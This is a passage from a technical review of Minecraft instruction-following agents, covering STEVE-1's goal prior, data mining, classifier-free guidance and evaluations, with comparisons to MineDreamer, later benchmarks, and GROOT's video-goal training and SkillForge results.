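The formula assumes that the goal embedding contains everything useful in the instruction. By the rules of probability, the second factor should be $p(\text{trajectory} \mid \text{goal}, \text{text})$, and unCLIP's decoder can take the caption as an additional input, but STEVE-1's policy never receives the text. Leaving out the text lets the policy train on recordings that have none, but the agent loses any part of an instruction that the embedding of a 0.8-second clip cannot express. For example, "Collect three logs and then stop" includes a number and an order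 of events, and a clip of an axe hitting a trunk would show neither.

### How the prior works

The prior is a conditional variational autoencoder, a type of network that can generate many different outputs for the same input. Its encoder and decoder each have two layers of 512 units. By a rough count from these sizes, the prior has two or three million weights, about 1 percent as many as the policy. MineCLIP stays frozen, so training changes only the prior.

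During training, the encoder receives the embedding of a labeled clip, $z_{\text{goal}}$, and the embedding of its text, $z_y$. It outputs the mean and variance for each of the 512 dimensions of a Gaussian, from which the model samples a vector $c$. The decoder then tries to reconstruct $z_{\text{goal}}$ from $c$ and $z_y$. The vector $c$ can carry details that the text doesn't specify, such as the kind of tree or the time of day.

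When a user gives an instruction, there is no clip to encode. The software instead draws $c$ from a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the decoder combines it with the text embedding to produce a goal. This only works if the values of $c$ in training resembled such draws, so the loss has one term for accurate reconstruction and another that keeps the encoder's output close to the standard Gaussian:

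$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p_\phi(z_{\text{goal}} \mid c, z_y)\Big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(c \mid z_{\text{goal}}, z_y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p_\phi$ is the decoder and $q_\phi$ is the encoder. In the first term, $c$ comes from the encoder. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty.

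This is the standard form of the loss. Lifshitz and colleagues published a looser formula, which writes the encoder as $q_\phi(z_{\text{goal}} \mid z_y)$, a distribution over clip embeddings given only the text, but then draws $c$ from it. If the formula is taken literally, the encoder never receives the clip, so $c$ can carry no information about it. The formula also omits $\beta$, although the accompanying settings list it as 0.001. The documentation of MineStudio, a Minecraft toolkit from CraftJarvis, repeats the published formula and describes it as a standard loss of this type, so the problem is most likely in the notation, not the method.

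### Fifty thousand more pairs

Lifshitz and colleagues collected the hand-written labels in a few hours with a simple web app that showed a person 16 frames from a random episode. The 2,000 clips contain 32,000 frames, or 27 minutes of play, which is 0.06 percent of the gameplay data.

To enlarge the set without more human labeling, the language model gpt-3.5-turbo was used to generate another 8,000 instructions. For each of the 10,000 instructions, a search through a sample of recorded episodes found the five clips whose MineCLIP embeddings were closest to that of the text. (The paper gives the sample size as 1,000 episodes in one place and 2,000 in another.) This added 50,000 pairs, so hand-labeled pairs make up less than 4 percent of the 52,000 used to train the prior. The search works despite the gap between text and video embeddings because it only ranks clips by their closeness to one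 text.

The mined pairs reproduce MineCLIP's own matches, including its mistakes, so they add no independent evidence about what words mean. The search always returns five clips, even if none of the sampled episodes shows what the instruction describes.

Many of the mined clips showed a player hitting a block that stayed intact, and STEVE-1 avoids breaking blocks when given such a clip as its goal. These bad matches are understandable, since a player swinging at a trunk looks much like "chop a tree" whether or not the log breaks. To correct for them, Lifshitz and colleagues replaced each mined clip with the one that starts 8 steps, or 0.4 seconds, later. The new clip keeps the second half of the old one and adds the next 8 frames, so it is more likely to show the block breaking. They report that this made the agent much more likely to finish breaking blocks, but they give no figures. The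 shift cannot fix every match, because breaking a log takes about three seconds. If the search finds a clip from early in that period, the log is still intact 0.4 seconds later.

It is also unclear how much the mined pairs help. Lifshitz and colleagues trained one prior on the 2,000 hand-labeled pairs alone and another on those plus the 50,000 mined pairs, and used both with the same policy. With the full set, the agent collected more dirt and seeds but slightly fewer logs, and it traveled slightly less far. The hand-labeled pairs were therefore enough to train a working prior.

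### Digging without the word "dig"

A network cannot learn much English from 2,000 short labels. To find out how much the prior needed to learn from them, Lifshitz and colleagues removed every instruction containing "dirt" or "dig", about a tenth of the total, and retrained the prior. The agent still dug holes and collected dirt when asked. Its performance fell slightly on all the tasks, including those unrelated to dirt, and they attribute this drop to the smaller training set.

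The experiment removed these words only from the prior's training data. MineCLIP had still learned them from narrated videos, and the policy had still trained on gameplay in which people dug. Some digging clips may also have stayed in the prior's data under other instructions, such as ones about mining stone. The experiment therefore shows that the prior can turn words it never trained on into goals, but not that an agent can learn to dig without examples.

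This would make sense if text and video embeddings were offset from each other in roughly the same way for every activity. Suppose that

$$z_{\text{goal}} \approx z_y + d,$$

with the same displacement $d$ for wood, water and dirt. The prior could then learn $d$ from instructions about wood and water and apply it to "get dirt", provided that MineCLIP had already put "get dirt" in the right place among the texts. Lifshitz and colleagues did not test whether MineCLIP's space has this shape, and the real relationship is probably messier. But they do describe the prior as learning a simple function, and they attribute most of STEVE-1's understanding of text to MineCLIP's text encoder.

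So few labels could be enough because STEVE-1 got its connection between words and Minecraft scenes from MineCLIP, which was trained on 640,000 narrated passages. The labels were needed only to extend that connection to the type of vector the policy accepts. This makes the comparison with LIMA's 1,000 examples a loose one. LIMA's base model had learned language in its own pretraining, but VPT had not, so STEVE-1 needed MineCLIP as a second pretrained model to supply it.

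The version of VPT that Baker and colleagues trained on captions gained much less from players' narration than MineCLIP did, although it had about eight times as much footage, assuming MineCLIP's clips average 12 seconds. The training objectives may explain part of the difference. A policy can ignore a caption that barely helps it predict keypresses, while MineCLIP can lower its loss only by connecting the words with what is on screen.

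### What was small and what was not

| Ingredient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written labels | 2,000 clips, 27 minutes of play | A few hours of human work |
| Further instructions | 8,000 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
| Mined text–clip pairs | 50,000 | Search with MineCLIP |
| Gameplay with recorded actions | 54 million frames, about 750 hours | 540 hours by contractors, 210 hours by VPT agents |
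| Computing for the tuning run | $60 | Eight A10G GPUs for 12 hours at May 2023 spot prices |
| Pretraining of VPT | About 70,000 hours of video | Web video with inferred actions |
| Pretraining of MineCLIP | 640,000 narrated passages | YouTube |

Tuning needed few text labels and little computing. The $60 pays for 96 GPU-hours at about 63 cents each, and Lifshitz and colleagues estimate that tuning added about 1 percent to the computing already spent on pretraining. The $60 covers a single run and excludes the experiments they needed to choose their settings.

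STEVE-1 required a large amount of gameplay. At the $20 an hour that OpenAI paid its contractors, 540 hours of play would cost about $10,800, or 180 times as much as the computing. Lifshitz and colleagues got these recordings for free because OpenAI had released them. They expect their method to transfer to other domains once those domains have a strong pretrained policy and a model that matches text with video. A team working in such a domain would also need hundreds of hours of recordings with known actions, or some way to generate them.

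STEVE-1 is good evidence that a pretrained Minecraft policy can be instruction-tuned with few text labels, but much weaker evidence that this takes little data when gameplay is counted too.

### Imagining the goal from the current view

STEVE-1's prior produces a goal from the text alone, whether the agent is facing a forest or standing at the bottom of a hole. Lifshitz and colleagues found that the agent often performed better with a video clip than with text, and they suggest giving the prior the agent's current view as one remedy. Zhou, Qin and colleagues (2024) built *MineDreamer*, an agent that works this way.

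MineDreamer uses an image generator, guided by a language model that accepts images, to turn the current frame and the instruction into a picture of how the screen might look a little further into the task. For "chop a tree", the picture could show the same tree from closer up. A network much like STEVE-1's prior then converts the current frame, the generated picture and the instruction into a goal embedding. The agent acts on that goal for a while, and the process repeats with a new frame.

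The image generator needed far more labeled data than STEVE-1's prior. It was trained on about 500,000 examples, each with a frame, a later frame and an instruction. About 400,000 of them came from events that the game logged automatically while contractors played, such as breaking a block, and the language model gpt-4-turbo worded the instructions. The method is also slow, because a good picture can take seconds to generate and the policy acts 20 times a second.

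MineDreamer uses STEVE-1's trained policy, so any improvement over STEVE-1 has to come from better goals. In tests of ten episodes per task, it collected 1.4 times as much wood, 1.7 times as many seeds and 2.1 times as much dirt as STEVE-1 did with text instructions. STEVE-1's results with text therefore understate what its policy can do. The extra wood and dirt are also a clear case of selection, since MineDreamer collected them without training the policy further.

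Zhou, Qin and colleagues also tested a version that generated only one picture, at the start of the episode. It collected 18.7 logs and 53.5 blocks of dirt, while the full method collected 24.3 and 65.2. STEVE-1 collected about 17 logs and 31 blocks of dirt, judging by the reported ratios. Most of the improvement over STEVE-1 on dirt therefore came from a better initial goal, while on wood it came mainly from updating the goal as the view changed. This breakdown is rough because the results varied widely between episodes.

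## Guidance at inference and what STEVE-1 achieved

Lifshitz and colleagues found that even after tuning, their policy often kept to its default behavior regardless of the goal embedding. They corrected much of this without further training by using classifier-free guidance, which changes how action probabilities are computed during play. It compares the policy's output with and without the goal and amplifies the difference.

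### Weak steering from captions

Baker and colleagues had faced the same problem when they trained VPT on video captions. They split the captioned footage into 30-second chunks and gave every frame in a chunk the same text: all the captions from those 30 seconds plus the lines just before and after. An OpenAI embedding model converted the text into a vector of 4,096 numbers, and a small network used that vector to shift the frame features. STEVE-1 adds its goals at the same point in VPT, so the location cannot explain why STEVE-1 follows instructions better.

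Baker and colleagues tested the result with seven sentences, such as "I'm going to collect seeds", and ran 1,000 five-minute episodes with each. That is enough to distinguish even the modest effects on wood, dirt and seeds from chance. Some effects were indirect. For example, the agent traveled more when told to collect seeds, probably because the grass that yields them doesn't grow everywhere. Baker and colleagues also watched recordings of the agent after telling it to make a house and saw no convincing steps toward one.

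Steering can be this weak even when training works correctly. If players who talk about chopping wood are only slightly more likely to attack at a given moment, a well-trained policy raises the probability of attacking only slightly. The cloning loss rewards accurate predictions of what such players do, including their digressions, whereas a user wants an agent that sticks to the request. STEVE-1's goals come from the next ten seconds of the recording and predict actions better than captions do, but the mismatch between the loss and what the user wants remains.

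### Exaggerating the difference a goal makes

Lifshitz and colleagues borrowed guidance from image generators, which use it to make pictures fit their captions more closely at the cost of variety. The method needs action scores both with and without a goal. STEVE-1's policy can produce both because training blanked the goal in a tenth of the examples. At every step of play, the software runs the network both ways and combines the two sets of scores, or logits:

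$$\text{guided logits} = (1+\lambda)\,f(o, z) - \lambda\,f(o).$$

Here $f(o,z)$ stands for the scores given the frames so far and the goal, $f(o)$ for the scores given the frames alone, and $\lambda$ for the strength of guidance. A logit is the logarithm of a probability, up to a constant, so the formula amounts to

$$p_{\text{guided}}(a) \;\propto\; p(a \mid o, z)\left(\frac{p(a \mid o, z)}{p(a \mid o)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

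The fraction is above 1 for actions that the goal makes more likely and below 1 for actions that it makes less likely. A larger exponent $\lambda$ widens the gap between these two groups. At $\lambda = 0$ the fraction has no effect, and the policy uses its ordinary goal-conditioned probabilities.

Suppose the policy chooses between attacking and one alternative, and attacks with probability 10 percent when it has the goal and 5 percent when it doesn't. At $\lambda = 6$, attacking gets a weight of $0.10 \times 2^6 = 6.4$, and the alternative gets $0.90 \times (0.90/0.95)^6 \approx 0.65$. The guided policy therefore attacks with probability $6.4/(6.4 + 0.65)$, or about 91 percent.

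| λ | Probability of attacking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 19% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 6 | 91% |

Small differences also matter because many tasks require repeating the same action. Breaking a log takes about 60 consecutive attack actions. In an invented example, the policy attacks with probability 97 percent at each step when given the goal and 95 percent without it. With the goal but no guidance, it completes 60 attacks in a row about 16 percent of the time. Guidance at $\lambda = 6$ raises the probability at each step to 99.87 percent, and the agent then completes all 60 about 93 percent of the time. Guidance could therefore greatly increase the wood an agent collects while barely changing any single step.

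Too much guidance can do harm. In the two-action example, a rare third action, such as dropping an item, might have a probability of 0.1 percent with the goal and 0.02 percent without it. Its weight at $\lambda = 6$ would be $0.001 \times 5^6 \approx 15.6$, more than twice that of attacking. A network's estimates of such small probabilities are unreliable, so under strong guidance a small error can make the agent choose the wrong action most of the time.

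Guidance leaves the network's weights unchanged and cannot produce an action that the goal-conditioned policy gives zero probability. Any improvement from guidance therefore comes from behavior the tuned policy already had. This does not show whether VPT had that behavior before tuning, because both sets of scores come from the tuned network.

### How much guidance adds

Performance peaked at a guidance scale $\lambda$ of about 5 to 7 and fell beyond that. (GROOT, the later video-instructed agent, uses a smaller value.) At the best setting, the agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt, 15 times as much wood and 23 times as many seeds as it did without guidance, and traveled 1.7 times as far. Lifshitz and colleagues write that guidance improves performance "by orders of magnitude", which overstates these results, since wood and seeds increased by a little over one order of magnitude and dirt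 by less than one.

Blanking goals during training does little harm. Lifshitz and colleagues trained one policy with blanking and one without, both with shorter jumps between goals than in the main agent. With guidance switched off, the policy trained without blanking did slightly better on a few measures. Only the policy trained with blanking could use $\lambda = 3$, and at that setting it collected two to three times as many items. The distance traveled hardly changed, perhaps because VPT already tends to run around.

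### The main evaluation

Lifshitz and colleagues tested the full agent on 11 short tasks, including chopping a tree, looking at the sky and opening the inventory. They ran ten episodes per instruction, each 3,000 steps (two and a half minutes) long, in ten different worlds. In each episode they recorded the largest number of logs, seeds and dirt blocks in the inventory at any moment, and the farthest horizontal distance from the starting point. For comparison, they ran 110 episodes of an early-game VPT model without instructions and took the caption-conditioned results from Baker and colleagues' paper. The table gives STEVE-1's performance with the relevant text instruction as a multiple of each baseline, and the last column repeats the effect of guidance.

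| Measure | Versus VPT without instructions | Versus caption-conditioned VPT | Best λ versus λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 75× | 3.3× | 7.5× |
| Wood | 4.9× | 4.4× | 15× |
| Seeds | 22× | 8.1× | 23× |
| Distance | 4.3× | 2.2× | 1.7× |

Each multiple in the first column depends heavily on what VPT does by default. VPT often chops trees without being asked, which leaves less room for improvement on wood, but it rarely gathers dirt. The highest dirt count that Lifshitz and colleagues report for any text instruction is 26.7 blocks, so a 75-fold increase implies that VPT alone averaged no more than about a third of a block. The increase is good evidence that the instruction controls what the agent does, but little evidence of how well the agent digs.

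Instructions also reduce unrelated activity. When told to break a flower, for example, STEVE-1 collected fewer logs than VPT did without instructions. An agent that had simply become better at collecting everything would not have collected fewer logs.

The comparison with caption-conditioned VPT is less controlled. Its episodes lasted five minutes, twice as long as STEVE-1's, so STEVE-1's advantage at equal length is probably larger than the table suggests. But the caption-conditioned policy ran without guidance, which may account for much of the gap. Dividing the second column by the third suggests that STEVE-1 without guidance would have collected less than half as much dirt, wood and seeds as the caption-conditioned policy. Even if those amounts were doubled to allow for the shorter episodes, STEVE-1 would still have collected less. By the same arithmetic, it would have collected only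 about a third as much wood as VPT without instructions.

These estimates are rough because they combine results from separate experiments. Still, they suggest that replacing captions with video goals would not have been enough on its own. The published results do not show how well the caption-conditioned policy would have followed instructions with guidance.

Most of the 11 tasks have no simple item count, so Lifshitz and colleagues first used MineCLIP to measure how close the agent came to each goal at any point in an episode. With video goals, the agent came closest to a goal when given that goal, except that it confused digging with getting dirt and swimming with going underwater. This test is somewhat circular because the policy was trained to reach goals in the same embedding space, so they also watched the recordings and judged success by eye. In the recordings, the agent broke wood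 more often than leaves when asked for leaves, explored more than it swam when asked to swim, and swam more than it went underwater when asked to dive.

According to the paper's summary, STEVE-1 "robustly" completes 12 of 13 tasks (these 11 and two longer ones). The count is a reasonable description of the range of tasks the agent can do, but a poor estimate of how reliably it does them, because the evaluation used ten episodes per instruction and partly subjective scoring.

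### Chaining goals

The two longer tasks were building a tower and crafting wooden planks. When Lifshitz and colleagues set a clip of the finished task as the agent's goal from the start of the episode, it almost never succeeded. They then split each task in two. For the first 1,500 steps, the goal was a clip of someone gathering dirt or chopping wood, and for the remaining 1,500 it was a clip of someone building the tower or crafting planks. With these chained goals, the agent built a tower in 50 percent of episodes and made planks in 70 percent.

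The agent changed its behavior almost immediately when the goal changed. In the tower task, its stock of dirt grew until the switch and then shrank as it climbed. Packed hindsight relabeling had prepared it for such switches. The agent's failure without chaining is also consistent with its training, which used only goals a few seconds away and so gave it little practice in working backward from a distant goal to what that goal requires.

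Chaining therefore shows that the agent can perform both halves of the task, but a person sets their order and timing. In these tests, the switch came after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the agent had gathered enough material.

The same division appears in a list of STEVE-1's other abilities. It can make a crafting table if it already has planks, place torches if they are in its hotbar (the row of items a player can select directly), and craft a wooden pickaxe if it has the materials and is already looking at a crafting table. Lifshitz and colleagues give no success rates for this list, but a test from a fresh start could miss an ability like crafting the pickaxe.

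### How wording changes the result

The wording of a request has a large effect too. Lifshitz and colleagues tried stringing together many phrases for the same thing, as users of image generators often do. The agent collected an average of 9.2 blocks when prompted with "get dirt" and 26.7 when prompted with "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt". The 95 percent confidence intervals, 5.7 to 12.7 and 19.9 to 33.5, do not overlap.

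The STEVE-1 paper reports that longer prompts yielded 1.6 times as much wood, twice as much dirt and 3.3 times as many seeds as short ones. Its figures for dirt are inconsistent, since the two averages it gives imply 2.9 times as much. Either way, the policy could collect far more than it did with the short prompt.

One possible reason is that MineCLIP learned from continuous speech, in which a player may name an activity several times. A two-word command is unlike that speech and more ambiguous. A long list of synonyms may produce a text embedding that the prior can more reliably turn into a clip of digging. Lifshitz and colleagues did not test this explanation. They describe finding good prompts as unintuitive and slow.

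Video goals often worked better than text, but some of the gap may come from how the goals were chosen. For each task, Lifshitz and colleagues searched a tenth of the gameplay data for clips close to the instruction, then picked one by hand that clearly showed someone completing the task. For text instructions, the prior sampled the goal automatically.

### Where the agent fails

One of STEVE-1's most common mistakes is pursuing a goal too broadly. Given a clip of someone punching a cow, the agent may run to the nearest animal of any kind and punch it. Lifshitz and colleagues connect this to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues something other than the intended goal. They suspect the cause is the MineCLIP embeddings, which place similar scenes close together.

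The same tendency can be useful, because a clip recorded in one world rarely shows exactly the objects present in another. If there is no cow nearby, hitting a sheep may be the closest available match. It becomes a problem when the requested animal is in view and the agent attacks a different one. This mistake seems to become less frequent with more training. When asked to look up and punch a tree, a version trained on less data often looked up and punched the air. After more training, the agent walked to a tree first. Lifshitz and colleagues observed these cases but did not measure how the error rate changed.

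Goal embeddings are also limited because they describe a kind of scene and don't identify a particular object. *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (2025) compares a new agent with seven others, including STEVE-1, on three groups of tasks. The easiest tasks need only a match in meaning, as in "chop tree". The next group requires interacting with a specific visible object, and the hardest requires interacting with an object the agent cannot currently see. Most of the older agents succeeded only in the first two groups, while the new agent completed 48 percent of the hardest tasks.

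STEVE-1 cannot obtain diamonds or build a house. It also struggles with more complicated crafting, such as making a boat, a bookcase or an enchanting table. Baker and colleagues' best reinforcement-learning policy sometimes made a diamond pickaxe, so an agent with the same controls can obtain diamonds. However, that policy learned one long routine from rewards, while STEVE-1 learned to reach many different goals a few seconds away.

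### Tests by other groups

In the MineDreamer experiments, Zhou and colleagues reran part of STEVE-1's evaluation, again with ten episodes per task. They started each episode in a suitable landscape, so that an agent asked for wood would not begin in a desert. Dividing their reported ratios shows that STEVE-1 collected about 20 times as much dirt, 5 times as much wood and 38 times as many seeds as VPT, and travelled about 2.3 times as far. A second group therefore also found STEVE-1 ahead of VPT on every measure it reran, although the multiples for dirt and seeds differed considerably from the original ones.

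Part of the difference comes from the baseline, because Zhou and colleagues used a VPT model trained by reinforcement learning. It averaged only three or four logs, judging by the ratios, but this does not make it bad at chopping trees. Its usual routine is to chop about four logs and turn them into planks, which removes them from the count. (Zhou and colleagues also describe STEVE-1 as tuned from this reinforcement-learning model, which conflicts with the GROOT paper's account that it started from an early-game model.)

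Zhou and colleagues also tried to get diamonds by chaining two instructions, first to dig down to a depth where diamonds are common and then to mine horizontally. STEVE-1 got no diamonds in 50 attempts, while MineDreamer, which uses the same policy with updated goals, succeeded 10 percent of the time. In the episode they describe, STEVE-1 reached the right depth and mined sideways for a long time before drifting down to the unbreakable rock at the bottom of the world and getting stuck. Its policy could perform the necessary actions, but a fixed goal didn't keep it at the right depth.

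The results look much weaker on broader sets of tasks. *OpenHA* (2025) argues that earlier work, including STEVE-1, relied on a small number of standard tasks, and introduces a benchmark of nearly 1,000. It divides them into embodied tasks in the game world, GUI tasks such as crafting in menus, and combat tasks. *GROW* (2026) reports results for more than 800 tasks in the same groups. STEVE-1 succeeded on 8.0 percent of the embodied tasks, 3.2 percent of the GUI tasks and 3.9 percent of the combat tasks, compared with 6.0, 0.8 and 3.6 percent for VPT, which receives no instructions.

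These small differences are compatible with a 75-fold increase in dirt collected. A count of dirt blocks rises when an agent repeats one easy activity, while a success rate over hundreds of tasks also depends on many activities that neither agent can perform, and instructions cannot help much with those.

Newer agents do far better on the same kind of test. The agent in *GROW*, a vision-language model trained further by reinforcement learning, succeeded on 59.6 percent of the embodied tasks and 68.4 percent of the GUI tasks. VPT and STEVE-1 now serve mainly as baselines, as in *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026). Long tasks are still difficult for current systems too. The agent in *HiSTEVE 1.0* reached the final goal in 42.9 percent of resource and crafting tasks and 14.3 percent of open-ended tasks on the paper's long-horizon benchmark.

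*MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines STEVE-1's limits in more detail. It tests the released weights, with text instructions and a guidance strength of 6, on 12 chains of tasks, such as collecting a log, then making planks, then sticks, and so on toward better tools. A run ends at the first failure, and every later stage counts as failed. STEVE-1 completed 8.4 percent of the planned stages and the VPT foundation model 4.1 percent. An agent that did nothing still scored 1.5 percent, because a few stages were already complete at the start.

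Most of STEVE-1's failures came early. Across all the chains, including some used only for calibration, it collected the required log in 24 of 42 attempts. Of the 21 runs that reached the next stage, 14 made planks, which is close to the 70 percent that Lifshitz and colleagues found for chained goals. Only 2 of the 13 runs that reached the stick stage made sticks, and neither of the two that reached the crafting table stage made a table.

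These results may understate what the policy can do. The benchmark allows at most 400 steps, or 20 seconds, for the first log, which is very little time to find a tree and break it. The instructions were also short task descriptions, without the lists of synonyms that had greatly improved STEVE-1's results. Most chains ran in only three worlds, so a few lucky or unlucky starts could change the scores substantially. Song and colleagues separately listed JARVIS-1's controller, which uses the same released STEVE-1 policy. It averaged 7.5 percent, and on one chain it scored 16.7 percent, compared with 30.0 for STEVE-1.

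VPT even beat STEVE-1 on the three chains that test variety, by 5.2 percent to 1.9 percent. The whole difference comes from a chain that requires five kinds of wood. VPT has valid results from two runs of that chain and completed one stage in one of them, while STEVE-1 completed no stages. This is too little evidence to conclude that tuning made the agent less versatile.

STEVE-1 can do more when another system plans for it, but the evidence is mixed. *MineEvolve* (2026) reports results on 70 long tasks from *MCU* (2023), a framework for testing game agents. On its own, STEVE-1 completed 25.6 percent of the tasks involving wooden items, 18.7 percent of those involving stone and 2.5 percent of those involving iron. It completed none of the tasks involving gold, redstone, diamonds or armor, and its overall rate was 7.3 percent. JARVIS-1, in which a language model breaks the task into shorter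 instructions, reached 41.8 percent overall. If JARVIS-1 used STEVE-1's policy in these tests, as it did in Song and colleagues' tests, then planning allowed the same low-level skills to complete many more tasks.

Song and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding a planner to JARVIS-1's controller lowered its score from 7.5 percent to between 1.5 and 2.8 percent, depending on the language model. Their planner moved to a new instruction every 120 steps, or six seconds, until it reached the last one on its list. Lifshitz and colleagues had kept each instruction for 75 seconds. Six seconds may be too short for the agent to walk to a tree and chop it down, so even a sensible plan could interrupt the agent before it finished an instruction.

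## GROOT, a goal space learned from video without a pretrained policy

STEVE-1's goals are 0.8-second clips, too short to show how a player carries out a task with several steps. GROOT, which the CraftJarvis team introduced in 2023, takes a 6.4-second reference video and tries to do what the player in it is doing. Its policy closely follows VPT's design and uses the same mouse and keyboard actions, but according to *GROOT*, the team trained it from scratch. This makes GROOT a useful comparison for STEVE-1, because it learned to follow instructions without starting from a policy, such as VPT, that already knew how to play. The only pretrained part of the video-instructed agent was EfficientNet-B0, a general network for processing images.

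GROOT learned from all of OpenAI's contractor recordings. *GROOT* puts them at about 2,000 hours and 1.6 billion frames, but at 20 frames a second, 2,000 hours come to only 144 million frames. The figure in hours is probably right. *GROOT-2* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which describes GROOT's successor, counts 160 million frames in the contractor data, although its appendix repeats the larger number. Deng and colleagues count 68 million frames in a portion that lasts about 1,000 hours. GROOT therefore had almost four times as much human play with recorded actions as STEVE-1's 540 hours. But it had no equivalent of VPT's 70,000 hours of web video, so it was trained on far less gameplay overall.

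### Learning goals by predicting the future

GROOT learns its goal embeddings and its policy together from recordings without goal labels, whereas STEVE-1 takes its goal embeddings from MineCLIP, whose weights stay fixed while the policy trains. *GROOT* gives the example of a player standing on grassland with an axe, in front of a tree. Some players chop the tree and others walk past it. Predicting the next frames requires knowing which the player intends and how the game responds to each action. The game responds the same way whatever the player intends, so only the intention has to be inferred. Training a network to predict the future through a small hidden variable should therefore lead it to encode the player's goal in that variable.

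Write $s_{0:t}$ for the frames up to now, $s_{t+1:T}$ for the frames that follow, and $g$ for the hidden goal. Training should make the real future as probable as possible, counting every goal the player might have:

$$\log p(s_{t+1:T} \mid s_{0:t}) = \log \sum_g p(s_{t+1:T}, g \mid s_{0:t}).$$

Nobody can compute this sum over all possible goals. GROOT therefore uses an encoder, $q$, which watches the whole clip, including the future, and infers a goal from it. Jensen's inequality then gives a lower bound that training can raise instead:

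$$\log p(s_{t+1:T} \mid s_{0:t}) \ge \mathbb{E}_{g \sim q}\big[\log p(s_{t+1:T} \mid s_{0:t}, g)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(g \mid s_{0:T})\,\|\,p(g \mid s_{0:t})\big).$$

The first term measures how well the goal and the past together predict the future. The second measures how much the encoder's inference of the goal differs from that of another network, which uses only the past.

The first term still requires predicting images, but each new frame results from an action:

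$$p(s_{\tau+1} \mid s_{0:\tau}, g) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_{0:\tau}, g)\; p(s_{\tau+1} \mid s_{0:\tau}, a).$$

The last factor describes the game itself, which the agent doesn't need to learn. Applying Jensen's inequality again leaves the log-probability that the policy $\pi$ gives to the action behind each new frame, plus a constant that training cannot change. An inverse dynamics model can infer that action from ordinary video, and the contractor data simply records it. Reversing the sign gives a loss to minimize:

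$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim q}\Big[\sum_{\tau} -\log \pi(a_\tau \mid s_{0:\tau}, g)\Big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(g \mid s_{0:T})\,\|\,p(g \mid s_{0:t})\big).$$

The first term is behavior cloning conditioned on a goal, as in STEVE-1, and the KL term limits how much information the goal can contain. CraftJarvis gave the KL term a weight $\beta$ of 0.01 and summed it over pasts of different lengths.

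The tree example shows what the KL term does. Suppose half of all players chop the tree, half walk past, and everything else about their actions is predictable. Without a goal, the policy can do no better than give each option a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the encoder marks each clip as "chop" or "walk past", that loss disappears, but the KL term rises to 0.69 because the network that has seen only the past still can't tell the two apart. If the encoder also records the color of a sheep that wanders into view later, with four colors equally likely, the KL term grows by another log 4, or about 1.39, without improving the policy's predictions. The penalty therefore discourages the encoder from storing details that don't help predict actions.

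### From a reference video to keypresses

GROOT's encoder reduces each of the clip's 128 frames to a vector of 1,024 numbers. A transformer reads these vectors all at once, together with an extra learned vector called a condition slot, and its output at that slot summarizes the clip. Two small layers turn the summary into the mean and spread of a Gaussian. The goal embedding is a sample from this Gaussian during training and its mean during play.

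The policy has four blocks, each combining a transformer layer taken from VPT's design with a cross-attention layer that brings in the goal. The cross-attention layer compares the network's current state with a set of stored vectors and takes a weighted mix of them. CraftJarvis argues that this lets the policy look up how much of the demonstrated task remains.

That explanation is doubtful for the final agent, which has only one condition slot. In standard attention, a single stored vector always gets a weight of 1, whatever the current state, so each cross-attention step supplies the same goal signal at every frame. This is much like STEVE-1's added shift, but GROOT supplies the signal in four places. If the policy tracks its progress, it must do so in its other layers.

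Unlike VPT's policy, GROOT's also receives its own previous action at each step. CraftJarvis found that this sped up training from scratch and made the agent's movements smoother. To give GROOT a task, a user records or finds a video of someone doing it, and the encoder turns 128 frames of that video into a goal.

### Showing a process or an outcome

STEVE-1's goal shows only how a stretch of play ends. *GROOT* argues that this leaves out too much about how to reach the outcome, so its goal summarizes the entire stretch that the policy must imitate.

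One of the team's test tasks, "dig three down and fill one up", shows the difference. The player digs a hole three blocks deep while standing in it, then looks up and closes the top with dirt. At the end the player sees only dirt, which could also happen after digging a tunnel. A 6.4-second video can show the player digging, looking up and placing the block.

Defining a goal by its outcome works well enough when players usually reach that outcome in the same way. STEVE-1 with video goals did better than GROOT on crafting tasks, especially making a crafting table. CraftJarvis attributes this to how common such tasks are in the recordings. A video that shows the process is also limited by its length, since 6.4 seconds is too short to show someone building a house.

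A process video can also combine tasks. CraftJarvis shortened a video of chopping trees and one of hunting animals, then joined them. With the joined video, GROOT chopped trees when it started in a forest and hunted when it started among animals, at about 60 percent of its performance with a video of that task alone. The agent apparently treats the joined video as a choice of activities and selects one based on its surroundings.

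### Thirty tasks judged by people

The team built Minecraft SkillForge, a benchmark of 30 tasks in six groups: collecting, exploring, crafting, using tools, surviving and building. In most episodes, the agent starts with the items it needs. In the snow golem task, for example, it has snow blocks and carved pumpkins within reach and only needs to stack them correctly. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can perform a skill, and mostly leaves out the preparation that stopped STEVE-1 in longer chains of tasks.

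Each agent produced ten 30-second videos per task, and three experienced players did the same tasks. Human judges compared pairs of videos and picked the one that came closer to completing the task, using a ranking written for that task. After 1,500 comparisons, the team computed Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. GROOT scored 150 points above the best earlier agent, STEVE-1 with video goals, which means it should win about 70 percent of comparisons between them. STEVE-1 with text came next, followed by the three VPT models. Human players scored far above all the agents.

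GROOT's lead was largest in building and tool use, where the order of actions matters most. The method of choosing goals was fairly even-handed. Three players recorded six videos for each task, all in a different landscape from the one used in the test. GROOT received the first 128 frames of the most suitable video, and STEVE-1 received the 16 frames that best expressed the task, taken from the six videos. But the judges were students from the Minecraft project group, and a preference between two videos doesn't show that either agent finished the task.

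The team also measured success on nine of the tasks. GROOT came close to the human score of 100 percent on six of them, including enchanting a sword, smelting food and sleeping in a bed. It built snow golems in 60 percent of attempts and made obsidian, by pouring water and lava together, in 50 percent. In recordings, it often failed to switch to the right item in its hotbar, a problem STEVE-1 shares.

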